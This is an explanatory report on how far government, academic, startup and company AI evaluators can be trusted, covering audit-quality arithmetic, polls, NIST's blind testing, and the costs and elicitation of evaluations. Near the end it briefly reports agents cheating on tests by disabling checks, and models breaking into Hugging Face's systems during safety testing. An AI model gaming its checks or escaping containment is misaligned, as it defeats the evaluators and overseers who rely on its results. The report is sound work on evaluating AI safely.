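# Who can be trusted to evaluate AI models: independence and technical capacity in government, universities, startups and AI companies

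## What do trust and performance mean in AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Companies that build models run evaluations to guide training and to decide whether a new model is ready for release. Governments, universities, startups and nonprofit groups run their own, and buyers, investors and regulators act on the results. Deciding who should do this testing is hard because the organisations with the least reason to bias a result often lack the money, access and engineering skill to test a leading model well. The companies that build the models have all three, but they have a stake in the results.

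The best-known form of evaluation is the benchmark, which compares models by giving them the same fixed set of tasks and scoring them by the same rule. MMLU, for years a standard benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions. One example, from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, asks for American GDP per head in 1850 and offers four answers between about $300 and about $15,000. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes evaluations that don't resemble exams, such as red-teaming, in which people search for ways to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a task with and without a model's help.

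Benchmarks remain popular partly because they are convenient. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published draft guidance on automated ones. CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the AI testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends automated benchmarks especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot serve every purpose.

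A developer that tests its own model carries out a first-party evaluation. A third-party evaluation is done by an organisation separate from both the developer and the customer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, classes contracted testing as second-party evaluation, while other writers call paid outside testers third parties too. The distinction matters because outside testing of leading models typically happens when the company opts in to it or commissions and pays for it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the company controls the terms in both cases.

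### Lambert's argument

In *Evaluations*, a March 2024 post on his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert wrote that AI evaluation used to be about performance and had come to be about both trust and performance. He worked at AI2, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that builds the OLMo language models. Test scores had once been little more than measurements, but over the previous year, he wrote, evaluations had become "as much a marketing piece as a measure". If a score helps to sell a model, readers have to ask whether the test was any good and whether the people who ran it would have published a bad result.

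Buyers cannot easily settle either question themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats benchmark scores as a credence good, the economist's term for something whose quality the customer cannot judge directly, like a mechanic's diagnosis. In its account, funders direct capital to high scorers, and regulators act on public signals because they cannot observe a model's abilities directly. An inflated score can therefore affect both funding and regulation before anyone detects it.

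Lambert next argued that rising prices had made evaluation hard for the people who use models, though it was still cheap for those who build them. A lab could once run its tests on the same chips it used for training, at negligible extra cost. By 2024, testing a chat model might mean paying people to compare answers, or paying for a commercial model to grade them. One run of AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a language model as judge, cost between $5 and $15. That is negligible for OpenAI or Google, but it adds up for a university lab that relies on donated computing credits. By 2026, Lambert was quoting more than $100,000 for an in-depth run of a modern set of tests in which models work through long tasks with tools.

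Lambert argued that few organisations remain that readers can trust "in a simple manner", as they can when an organisation has no reason to manipulate results. Every corporation that tries to make money on AI loses some of that trust, he said. He described trust and technical leadership as "anti-correlated", meaning that the organisations that could earn trust tend not to be leading technical voices on how models work.

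He then compared organizations on trust and performance. NIST had "an abundance of trust and little to offer on performance", which he thought natural for a government body. Academics were in a similar position but offered somewhat more performance. Startups excited him because of their technical promise in areas such as automated red-teaming and monitoring products already in use. Corporations had the means but were losing trust. He wrote that AI2 could provide both trust and performance, because its OLMo models kept it technically relevant and it could pay for expensive methods such as human testing. He also saw a role for governments, which are good at spending money purely for the sake of trust. They might pay for held-out tests, which are expensive to maintain and whose questions stay secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

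Lambert's placing of AI2 deserves less weight because he worked there, as he said openly, and the same Interconnects post announced RewardBench, his own new tool for evaluating reward models (the models that grade answers while another model is in training). AI2 also builds models, so it has its own products to compare with everyone else's. Lambert is also inconsistent about money. He writes that AI2 can pay for human testing, but a little later that human testing is not really doable there for every model. These problems don't make the general claim wrong, but it rests on one well-placed observer's impression of a handful of organisations. Lambert measured neither trust nor performance, so "anti-correlated" is best read loosely.

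The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, arrived at much the same division in the same month, after collecting public comments on how to hold AI developers to account. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA judged companies' internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones, and noted that insiders benefit from access to the relevant material. It also warned that organisations may go easier on themselves than outsiders would, and called independence crucial to public trust. The comments it cited came from interested parties on both sides. It cited trade associations and companies, including the US Chamber of Commerce and Workday, on the immaturity of outside assessment, and Trail of Bits, a firm that sells security audits, on the importance of independence.

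A split between trust and performance is likely because building and selling a leading model gives a company computing power, staff who know the model well, and unrestricted access to it. It also gives the company a reason to want a good score.

Lambert uses "performance" to describe evaluators, but most people in AI use the word for a model's score. "Technical capacity" is a clearer term for what an evaluator can detect, given its money, computing power, staff, time and access to the model. In practice, an evaluator's capacity and a model's performance are easy to confuse, because a low score can come from a weak model or a weak test. Lambert gives an extreme example in the 2026 lecture. On one environment of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. A harness is the software around a model during a test,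 including its tools, memory, instructions and limits. Building one is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. An honest evaluator without that skill would have reported that the model could not do the task. If the task were dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, that mistake would make the model seem safer than it is.

Trust means justified confidence that an evaluator will report what it finds, regardless of who gains or loses. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation in a similar way. Independent evaluators use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and access. According to the paper, this autonomy also requires the capability to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts.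 None of these conditions can substitute for another, because an evaluator that is free to publish may still rely on precarious equipment, or have excellent equipment but face restrictions on what it may publish.

### Finding a flaw and reporting it

An evaluator needs both qualities, because a great deal of one does not make up for a lack of the other. Accountants have had longer to think about this than AI researchers, and company accounts still get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI systems do (Brundage, 2026). According to *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng), one of the two most cited definitions of audit quality comes from *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), which defines it as the joint probability that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it.

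The definition carries over to AI as a small model. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented; they describe no real evaluator. Let d be the chance that an evaluator finds a serious flaw that exists, and let r be the chance that the evaluator reports a flaw it has found. The public learns of the flaw only if both things happen, which has probability d × r. A flawed model therefore passes with probability 1 − d × r. Assume that there are no false alarms, so a sound model always passes, and that before any testing there is a 20% chance of a serious flaw. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model has a flaw after it has passed is

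0.2 × (1 − d × r) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − d × r) + 0.8].

| Evaluator | d | r | Chance that a flawed model passes | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but weak | 0.4 | 0.98 | 61% | 13% |
| Strong but conflicted | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% | 12% |
| Strong and honest | 0.9 | 0.98 | 12% | 3% |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. The honest but weak evaluator finds 80 of the flaws and reports 78. It passes the other 122 flawed models along with the 800 sound ones, so 122 of its 922 passes (13%) are mistaken. The strong but conflicted evaluator finds 180 flaws but reports only 90, so 110 of its 910 passes (12%) are mistaken. The strong and honest evaluator also finds 180 but reports 176, so only 24 of its 824 passes (3%) are mistaken.

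Improving an evaluator's stronger quality barely helps. If the weak evaluator were perfectly honest, the chance that a model it passes has a flaw would still round to 13%. If the conflicted evaluator found every flaw, that chance would fall only to 11%. Because d and r are multiplied, the benefit of improving one is proportional to the other.

The 12% and 13% are close only because of the numbers chosen. If the conflicted evaluator reported 80% of the serious flaws it found, the chance of a flaw after a pass would be between 6% and 7%, half the figure for the honest but weak evaluator. With these values of d, the strong evaluator could hide up to 56% of the serious flaws it found and its pass would still be worth at least as much as the weak evaluator's. So a reader who suspects companies of hiding the occasional bad result, rather than half of them, should still prefer a company's test to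 one by an honest outsider with poor tools. Much of the dispute over who should evaluate AI is about what share of the flaws they find companies report (r) and what share of flaws outsiders can detect (d).

A d of 0.4 can easily occur. Suppose a flaw appears on one prompt in every 1,000, and an evaluator runs 520 prompts, the size of the public safety benchmark AdvBench. If the prompts are independent and the scoring catches every harmful answer, the chance of seeing the flaw at least once is 1 − 0.999<sup>520</sup>, or about 0.41. Reaching 0.9 would take about 2,300 prompts. If the flaw appears on one prompt in 100,000, the same 520 prompts give a d of about 0.005, so even a completely honest evaluator would almost certainly miss it.

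*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a related limit on how well a clean test result can distinguish a risky model from one that misbehaves half as often. If the risky model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the tested model is the risky one by only 0.77. An evaluator who initially put the probability at 20% would lower it to about 16%. If the risky model misbehaves on one prompt in 100, the same result would lower the probability from 20% to below 2%. Evaluators can get more evidence by using more prompts or more skilful attacks. In an example with made-up rates, an attack succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe model and one time in ten against a safe one. A single failure of that attack provides as much evidence as a clean run of roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate.

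The simple model leaves out a good deal, including false alarms. If evaluators wrongly fail one in ten sound AI models, the chance of a flaw after a pass from the honest but weak evaluator rises only slightly, from 13% to 14%. The effect on fails is larger, because in the simple model a fail proves a flaw, but with false alarms at this rate, a fail from the strong and honest evaluator is right about 69% of the time. Some evaluators may also have a motive to raise false alarms, for example if they compete with the developer or sell fixes for the flaws they report.

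Detection (d) and reporting (r) also affect each other. An evaluator with a stake in the result can avoid having to suppress bad findings by not testing where it might find them. An outside evaluator that relies on the developer for capacity may lose some independence, since frontier companies, as Kalkar and colleagues describe, largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests and what the public sees. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the computing power, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence. Pressure to report can also reduce detection. BSA, a software industry group, told NTIA that compulsory publication of internal assessments would make them less thorough. The group had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is believable.

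A company can also find a flaw, keep quiet and fix it before release. The low r then leaves the public uninformed but not in danger, so the model above overstates the harm. As time passes, it understates the harm instead. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, so an old pass means little for an updated AI model.

The most awkward omission is that readers see the pass but not d or r. Someone who mistakes the strong but conflicted evaluator for an honest one will put the chance of a flaw at 3% when it is 12%. Someone who thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be either will estimate about 8%. The original definition of audit quality allowed for this because it used the probability as assessed by the market. The value of a pass to the public therefore depends on what people believe about the evaluator, and they can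 trust it too much or too little.

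## Whom do people trust to evaluate AI, and on what grounds?

Lambert assumed that people already trust NIST and academics. Surveys support him on universities but much less on government, at least in the United States. However, pollsters usually ask about government as a whole, not about a measurement agency like NIST.

### What people tell pollsters

In 2025, the polling company Gallup ran a nationally representative survey on who should test AI with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US nonprofit concerned with technological competition. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 72% of adults said independent experts should conduct safety tests before AI systems are released, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. Because the first two shares add up to 120%, at least 20% of adults must have chosen both independent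 experts and the government, so wanting independent experts doesn't mean rejecting government tests. "Independent experts" is also an appealing label that doesn't specify who employs them, so a government scientist at NIST could count as either.

Support for outside testing is even broader when pollsters ask about it as a principle. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults in June 2026 and found that 89% supported compulsory third-party review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). When asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Most people seem to support independent review without having a view on who should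 judge a particular model.

Polls by two advocacy groups match Gallup's ranking, though they deserve less weight because both groups want more oversight of AI. Fathom (2025) found that 56% of Americans trusted independent subject matter experts to govern AI, while 35% trusted the federal government. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), scientific organisations and national regulators ranked above AI companies as the bodies that should determine how advanced AI develops.

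Trust in government to regulate AI is separate from trust in its tests. Someone can doubt that Congress will pass a sensible law and still believe a NIST measurement. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. A smaller share, 59%, did not trust US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

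The total combines opposite shifts in the two parties. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that the share of Democrats and Democratic leaners without confidence in the government rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. Pew's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. In most of those countries, as in the United States, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people. A government evaluator could therefore lose many people's trust after an election even if its tests stayed the same.

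American evaluators also face scepticism abroad. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that, across the countries surveyed, a median of 53% of people trust the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

More people trust universities with AI than trust technology companies or government. For *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, asking how much confidence they had in various institutions "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". In advanced economies, 85% had moderate to high confidence in universities and research institutions, 64% in big technology companies and 58% in their government. In emerging economies the figures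 were 88%, 84% and 65%. Government came last in both groups, whereas Lambert's argument would suggest that it should rank above the technology companies.

However, the question was about building and using AI, not testing it. People who trust a university to use AI well would probably trust it to test AI too, but few respondents are likely to have considered academic ties to industry. Counting "moderate" confidence as trust is also generous. In advanced economies, only 50% of respondents had high confidence in universities, and 26% in government.

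In the same survey, independent assurance appealed to fewer people than any of the other seven safeguards listed. About 74% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if an independent third party had assured it, compared with 84% for monitoring of the system's accuracy and reliability and 86% for a right to opt out of having one's data used. KPMG sells assurance, so it had no obvious reason to want that result.

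### Reasons to trust a tester

An evaluator can be popular without being trustworthy. People have good reason to trust an evaluator if its position or conduct makes honest reporting likely. It might have no product to sell, publish its methods, face open criticism, be legally accountable, or have a record of reporting unwelcome results. NIST arguably has all five of these features, so it is a good case for examining how much trust each one justifies.

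NIST sells no AI models, so it lacks the most obvious motive to shade an evaluation, which is to protect sales. But it describes its mission as promoting "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness", which could lead it to prefer that American models score higher than foreign ones. It is also part of a government with its own political priorities, which could give it another motive. This concern applies most directly to CAISI.

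NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, whose title uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of AI, traces the agency's work in this area to tests of automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. NIST has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. Its December 2019 report on face recognition is better evidence that it can be trusted than the length of this record, because few developers can have welcomed the findings. NIST ran nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people, and found that accuracy differed between demographic groups for most of the algorithms.

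This is good evidence that NIST reports what it finds (r in the earlier model). It is weaker evidence about d, the chance that NIST would find a serious flaw in a leading AI model, because face-matching algorithms are easier to test. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, and testers don't need skilled prompting to get the algorithm's best performance.

### Blind testing

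The design of the face recognition tests also gives people a reason to trust them. Developers submit their algorithms as compiled libraries that fit an interface NIST specifies, so NIST does not need to see the source code. NIST runs every algorithm on the same photographs, scores them by the same measures and publishes the results under the developers' names. It tested 127 algorithms this way for a 2018 report.

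NIST withholds most of the photographs from developers. One collection in the 2018 tests came from the internet, so developers could have seen some of its images, but they did not know which ones NIST had chosen. NIST was already withholding test data in its face recognition test of 2006. The programme now runs continuously, and on its main tracks a developer can submit an algorithm once every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). That limit makes it harder for developers to tune an algorithm to the hidden test by submitting many small variations.

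NIST has used a different arrangement in its Text Retrieval Conference, which began in 1992 and evaluates the technology behind search engines. Participants run their own systems on a shared collection of documents and send the results to NIST, which judges them.

Many public and private buyers of face recognition expect or require a NIST evaluation in their contracts, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. This is arguably better evidence of trust than an opinion poll, because a buyer who relies on a bad test suffers the consequences. Sellers value the results too. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the French company Idemia Public Security advertised first place in most of the scenarios of one NIST test. The company can use the score in its marketing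 but cannot change it, and customers can look up the scenarios in which Idemia did not come first.

Blind testing reduces the need to trust developers but increases the need to trust whoever holds the test data. NIST can publish its method, its measures and everyone's scores, but publishing the photographs would spoil the test. Without the photographs, outsiders have trouble spotting a mislabelled image or a collection that represents some groups badly.

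### The AI Technology Evaluation programme

In July 2026 NIST brought this design to newer AI models with its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE). NIST (2026) describes its role as that of a "neutral 3rd party". Data providers supply an original dataset that others cannot access and a meaningful task to perform on it, while model providers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data and publishes each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty.

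Under AITE, a model's developer doesn't choose or see the questions, run the test, or decide which scores to publish. The data provider knows the questions but doesn't run the test. Either would need help from the other or from NIST to rig a result. This protection would be weaker if the same organisation supplied both a dataset and a model tested on it.

All three initial tests involve analysing images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in human genomes, and 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies. NIST published a test plan and a scoring measure for each test.

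The programme is still small. It launched with results from a single model, which NIST calls only "Example Model 1". Its first phase will admit a "very limited number" of additional tests and models, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks eventually. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor score can stay out. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. AITE so far keeps the most trustworthy part of NIST's older work, but none of its three tests measures dangerous abilities or a tendency to misbehave, which are what worry people most about leading models.

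The design also works best when the developer hands over the software. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the secret questions there, and their secrecy then depends partly on the developer.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG affair

NIST's record includes one serious failure of trust, which involved a standard rather than a test, though the same grounds for trust were at stake. In 2006 NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm for generating random numbers. Encryption uses random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

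The algorithm keeps a secret number s and uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it calculates the point sQ and outputs most of its x-coordinate. It then takes the x-coordinate of another point, sP, as its next secret number. Now suppose that somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, and recover sQ. Multiplying by d gives

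d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which reveals the next secret number and so every later output. Working out d from P and Q alone is infeasible, but whoever chose the points could have chosen them so as to know it. Such a person would have a backdoor that nobody else could use.

In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had used its influence over NIST to insert such a backdoor. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* describes the damage to NIST's reputation among cryptographers. The standard was public, and experts had been suspicious of the algorithm for years. This was partly why few people used it, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). Publication and open criticism protected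 users who followed the debate, but they did not make NIST act, and it withdrew its support for the algorithm only in April 2014.

Legal accountability had mixed effects. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 made NIST responsible for security standards for much of the federal government and directed it to consult agencies such as the NSA. NIST was therefore following the law when it took advice from the NSA, which people later accused of misleading it. But NIST also had a standing outside committee that could review the affair in public. The committee called in seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf.

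The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) praised NIST for its openness during the review and pointed to procedural weaknesses that had let the algorithm in. It did not rule on whether the NSA had planted a backdoor. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be able to assess the NSA's advice "and reject it when warranted".

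That advice complicates Lambert's division between trust and performance. NIST had a good reputation and no product to sell, but it lost trust because it relied on an agency with more expertise and a different mission. An AI evaluator that has to take a developer's or an intelligence agency's word on technical questions could lose trust in the same way, even if its own staff are honest.

NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from a revised draft of the standard in April 2014. In a progress report the following year, NIST (2015) promised to disclose all comments on draft standards, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It also promised to release its analyses of algorithms and to hold open competitions where experts had not agreed on an approach. It directed another $6 million to its work on cryptography, partly to hire experts. A new appeals procedure would cover complaints that NIST had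 not followed its stated process, but not challenges to a standard's technical content. NIST was still reviewing its formal agreement with the NSA.

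## What does it take to evaluate a leading AI model well?

NIST's trouble over Dual_EC_DRBG came partly from a shortage of expertise. An evaluator of leading AI models also needs experts, as well as money to run the models, secure facilities, time before release, and access that only the developer can grant. A shortage of any of these usually makes a model look less capable than it is. A model can fail a task it is able to do for many reasons, such as a badly written prompt, a broken tool or a limit on how long it may work, but it rarely completes a long task by luck. If the ability is dangerous, the shortage lowers d, the evaluator's chance of finding a serious flaw.

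### What a test costs

AlpacaEval, which Interconnects priced in March 2024, only required models to write answers to questions. Many tests of leading models now involve agents, models that work through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and retrying when something fails. Every step uses tokens, the fragments of text by which companies charge for their models.

Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), using nine models and nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the cost of individual runs on that leaderboard. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives costs for other tests, including PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch.

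| Test | Cost | What the money buys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | $5–15 | One run of one model | Interconnects |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding, 50-task version) | $163 median, $1,600 highest | One attempt at each task by one agent | Ndzomga |
| GAIA (general assistance, 165 tasks) | $140 median, $2,829 highest | One attempt at each task by one agent | Ndzomga |
| PaperBench (20 papers) | About $9,500 | One attempt at each paper by one agent, with grading | Hugging Face |
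| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | About $40,000 | Nine models on nine benchmarks | Kapoor and Stroebl |

AlpacaEval was cheap even for its time, so the table exaggerates the rise. According to Hugging Face, running one commercial model through HELM, a broad set of 42 test scenarios, cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees in 2022.

The cost of a test is the number of tasks times the number of attempts per task times the average price of an attempt. The most expensive agent that Ndzomga lists for GAIA cost $17.14 per task, so one attempt at each of the 165 tasks cost about $2,830. Eight attempts per task, the number Hugging Face uses in its example of a statistically credible test, would cost about $22,600. Comparing six agents at that price would cost about $136,000.

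The price of an evaluation depends heavily on the model. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, reported that its main set of tests cost $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.25 for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives an average cost of $6.24 per task for the OpenAI model of that name, run at its highest effort setting on a later version of the set. The model produced 54.3 million tokens of output at $50 per million, or about $2,700 for the output alone. The two versions contain different tests, so the difference between $3.25 and $6.24 is not purely a rise in price.

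An evaluator short of money can use fewer tasks, but this makes the score less certain. If a model solves half of 165 tasks, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 165), or about 8 percentage points in either direction. If it solves half of 50 tasks, the margin is about 14 points.

Cutting the number of attempts is riskier when the ability is dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an agent can break into a certain network on one attempt in ten. An evaluator who lets it try once has a 90% chance of missing the ability. With ten attempts the chance of missing it is still 35%, and it takes 22 attempts to get below 10%. A single attempt can also make a product look more dependable than it is. Hugging Face cites a test of customer-service agents in which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs.

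Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks. Ndzomga found that running only the tasks with past success rates between 30% and 70% cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and kept the ranking of agents largely intact. Estimates of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable, especially when the agents used an unfamiliar harness. The ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing between products, but a safety evaluator needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold. This method also drops the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability might show first.

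Evaluators could also save money by reusing each other's results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared database whose contents would cost up to an estimated $370,000 to reproduce, excluding agents and repeated runs. But readers of reused results have to trust whoever ran the original test.

Cost also determines which models get tested. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses results for 54 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, but only nine have results on every benchmark.

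### Token budgets and elicitation

Evaluators cap the number of tokens an agent may use on each task, partly to control costs. If the cap is too low, the agent fails tasks it could have finished.

The UK government tests leading models through its AI Security Institute (AISI). In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described its experiment with Irregular, a company that also evaluates models' hacking abilities. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at its private hacking tasks, and a tool that condensed their earlier work to help them keep track of it. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than older models did.

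Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, each adding a little over five percentage points. If the pattern continued, getting from 30% to 55% would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

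AISI's follow-up study, *More compute, more capability*, estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The larger budget also made the trend in measured progress about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year. On one simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

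Larger token budgets may help more in hacking than in most tasks, because an agent can try an attack and see whether it worked. AISI found a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rose from 1 million tokens to 10 million, but on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found gains in mathematics and recommends that evaluators publish scores across a range of budgets. Readers could then see whether a model had stopped improving or had only run out of tokens.

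Giving a model a large budget for each attempt is not always expensive. Attempts in AISI's March experiment cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost $7,800 per model. That is a lot for some university labs, but an evaluator that can afford it and still sets a low cap is choosing to learn less about what the model can do.

Using more compute does not guarantee a better result. Kapoor and Stroebl found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of their runs. This is consistent with AISI's finding, because a higher cap lets a model keep working, while a higher effort setting changes how much it reasons along the way. Kapoor and Stroebl also tested earlier models, which probably made poorer use of the extra effort. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, scored 43 at the lowest effort setting and 57 at the highest when Artificial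 Analysis tested it.

The harness can matter as much as the budget. In a Hugging Face comparison on GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% at a cost of $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686. IBM Research reports that scores on nominally the same test can differ by up to 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers traced conflicting results for the same model to different harnesses.

Poor elicitation can also overstate ability. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score on the test questions improves may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, addresses this in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that evaluators explore with a handful of the questions, adjust their methods on 70–80%, and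 keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Splitting the questions this way requires more of them, which is a problem if experts have to write each one.

Agents sometimes cheat on tests, for example by finding the answers online or disabling the checks on their work. An evaluator who lacks the time or skill to read the test records may count this cheating as success. The records can also show that a broken tool made the score too low.

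### Questions and human baselines

Writing questions that leading models cannot easily answer takes a lot of expert time. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, has only 100 documents, but Artificial Analysis reports that experts wrote 1,275 criteria for grading the answers.

Hacking tests can require buying information as well as expert time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about these flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on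 it. Canal has some interest in stressing the difficulty because EquiStamp's business is building tests, but few evaluators could pay even a fraction of that price.

If an evaluator has only easier questions, a model may score close to 100%, which sets a minimum for its ability but no maximum. This has already happened to AISI. The longest task in its main set of hacking tests takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon in the budget experiment is an extrapolation. In a separate analysis, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest tasks almost every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. That result is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at the same budget, and suggests the estimates become very rough once models reach the limit of a test.

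Evaluators also need human baselines, the results of people attempting the same tasks. Without them, a score of 40% could mean that a model is far behind human experts or well ahead of them. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills by the nonprofit evaluator METR, has a baseline of 71 attempts by experts, each limited to eight hours. In a later study, METR valued skilled human work at $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the baseline's maximum of 568 hours would cost $85,200, about 100 times Hugging Face's highest estimate of the computing cost of running a model through the test once.

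The evaluator can reuse a baseline for later models as long as the tasks remain hard enough. Measuring reliability takes even more work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that estimating the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would require many more tasks, all very short. Good baselines are harder to collect for such short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

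### Secure facilities and time

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers want to protect their models during an outside evaluation, while evaluators want to protect their held-out tests. Leaked test questions can inflate later scores. If the evaluator cannot protect the developer's secrets, the developer has good reason to offer only shallow access, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss.

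Secure facilities also have to contain the model. Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems on their own during safety testing. An evaluator without a well-isolated network would have to skip the most dangerous tests or risk causing the harm it was trying to measure.

In some fields, outsiders are better equipped than AI companies to evaluate a model, although companies usually have more technical capacity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, says that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified or highly specialised areas, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. For example, a government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons can judge a model's answers about them in ways an AI company cannot.

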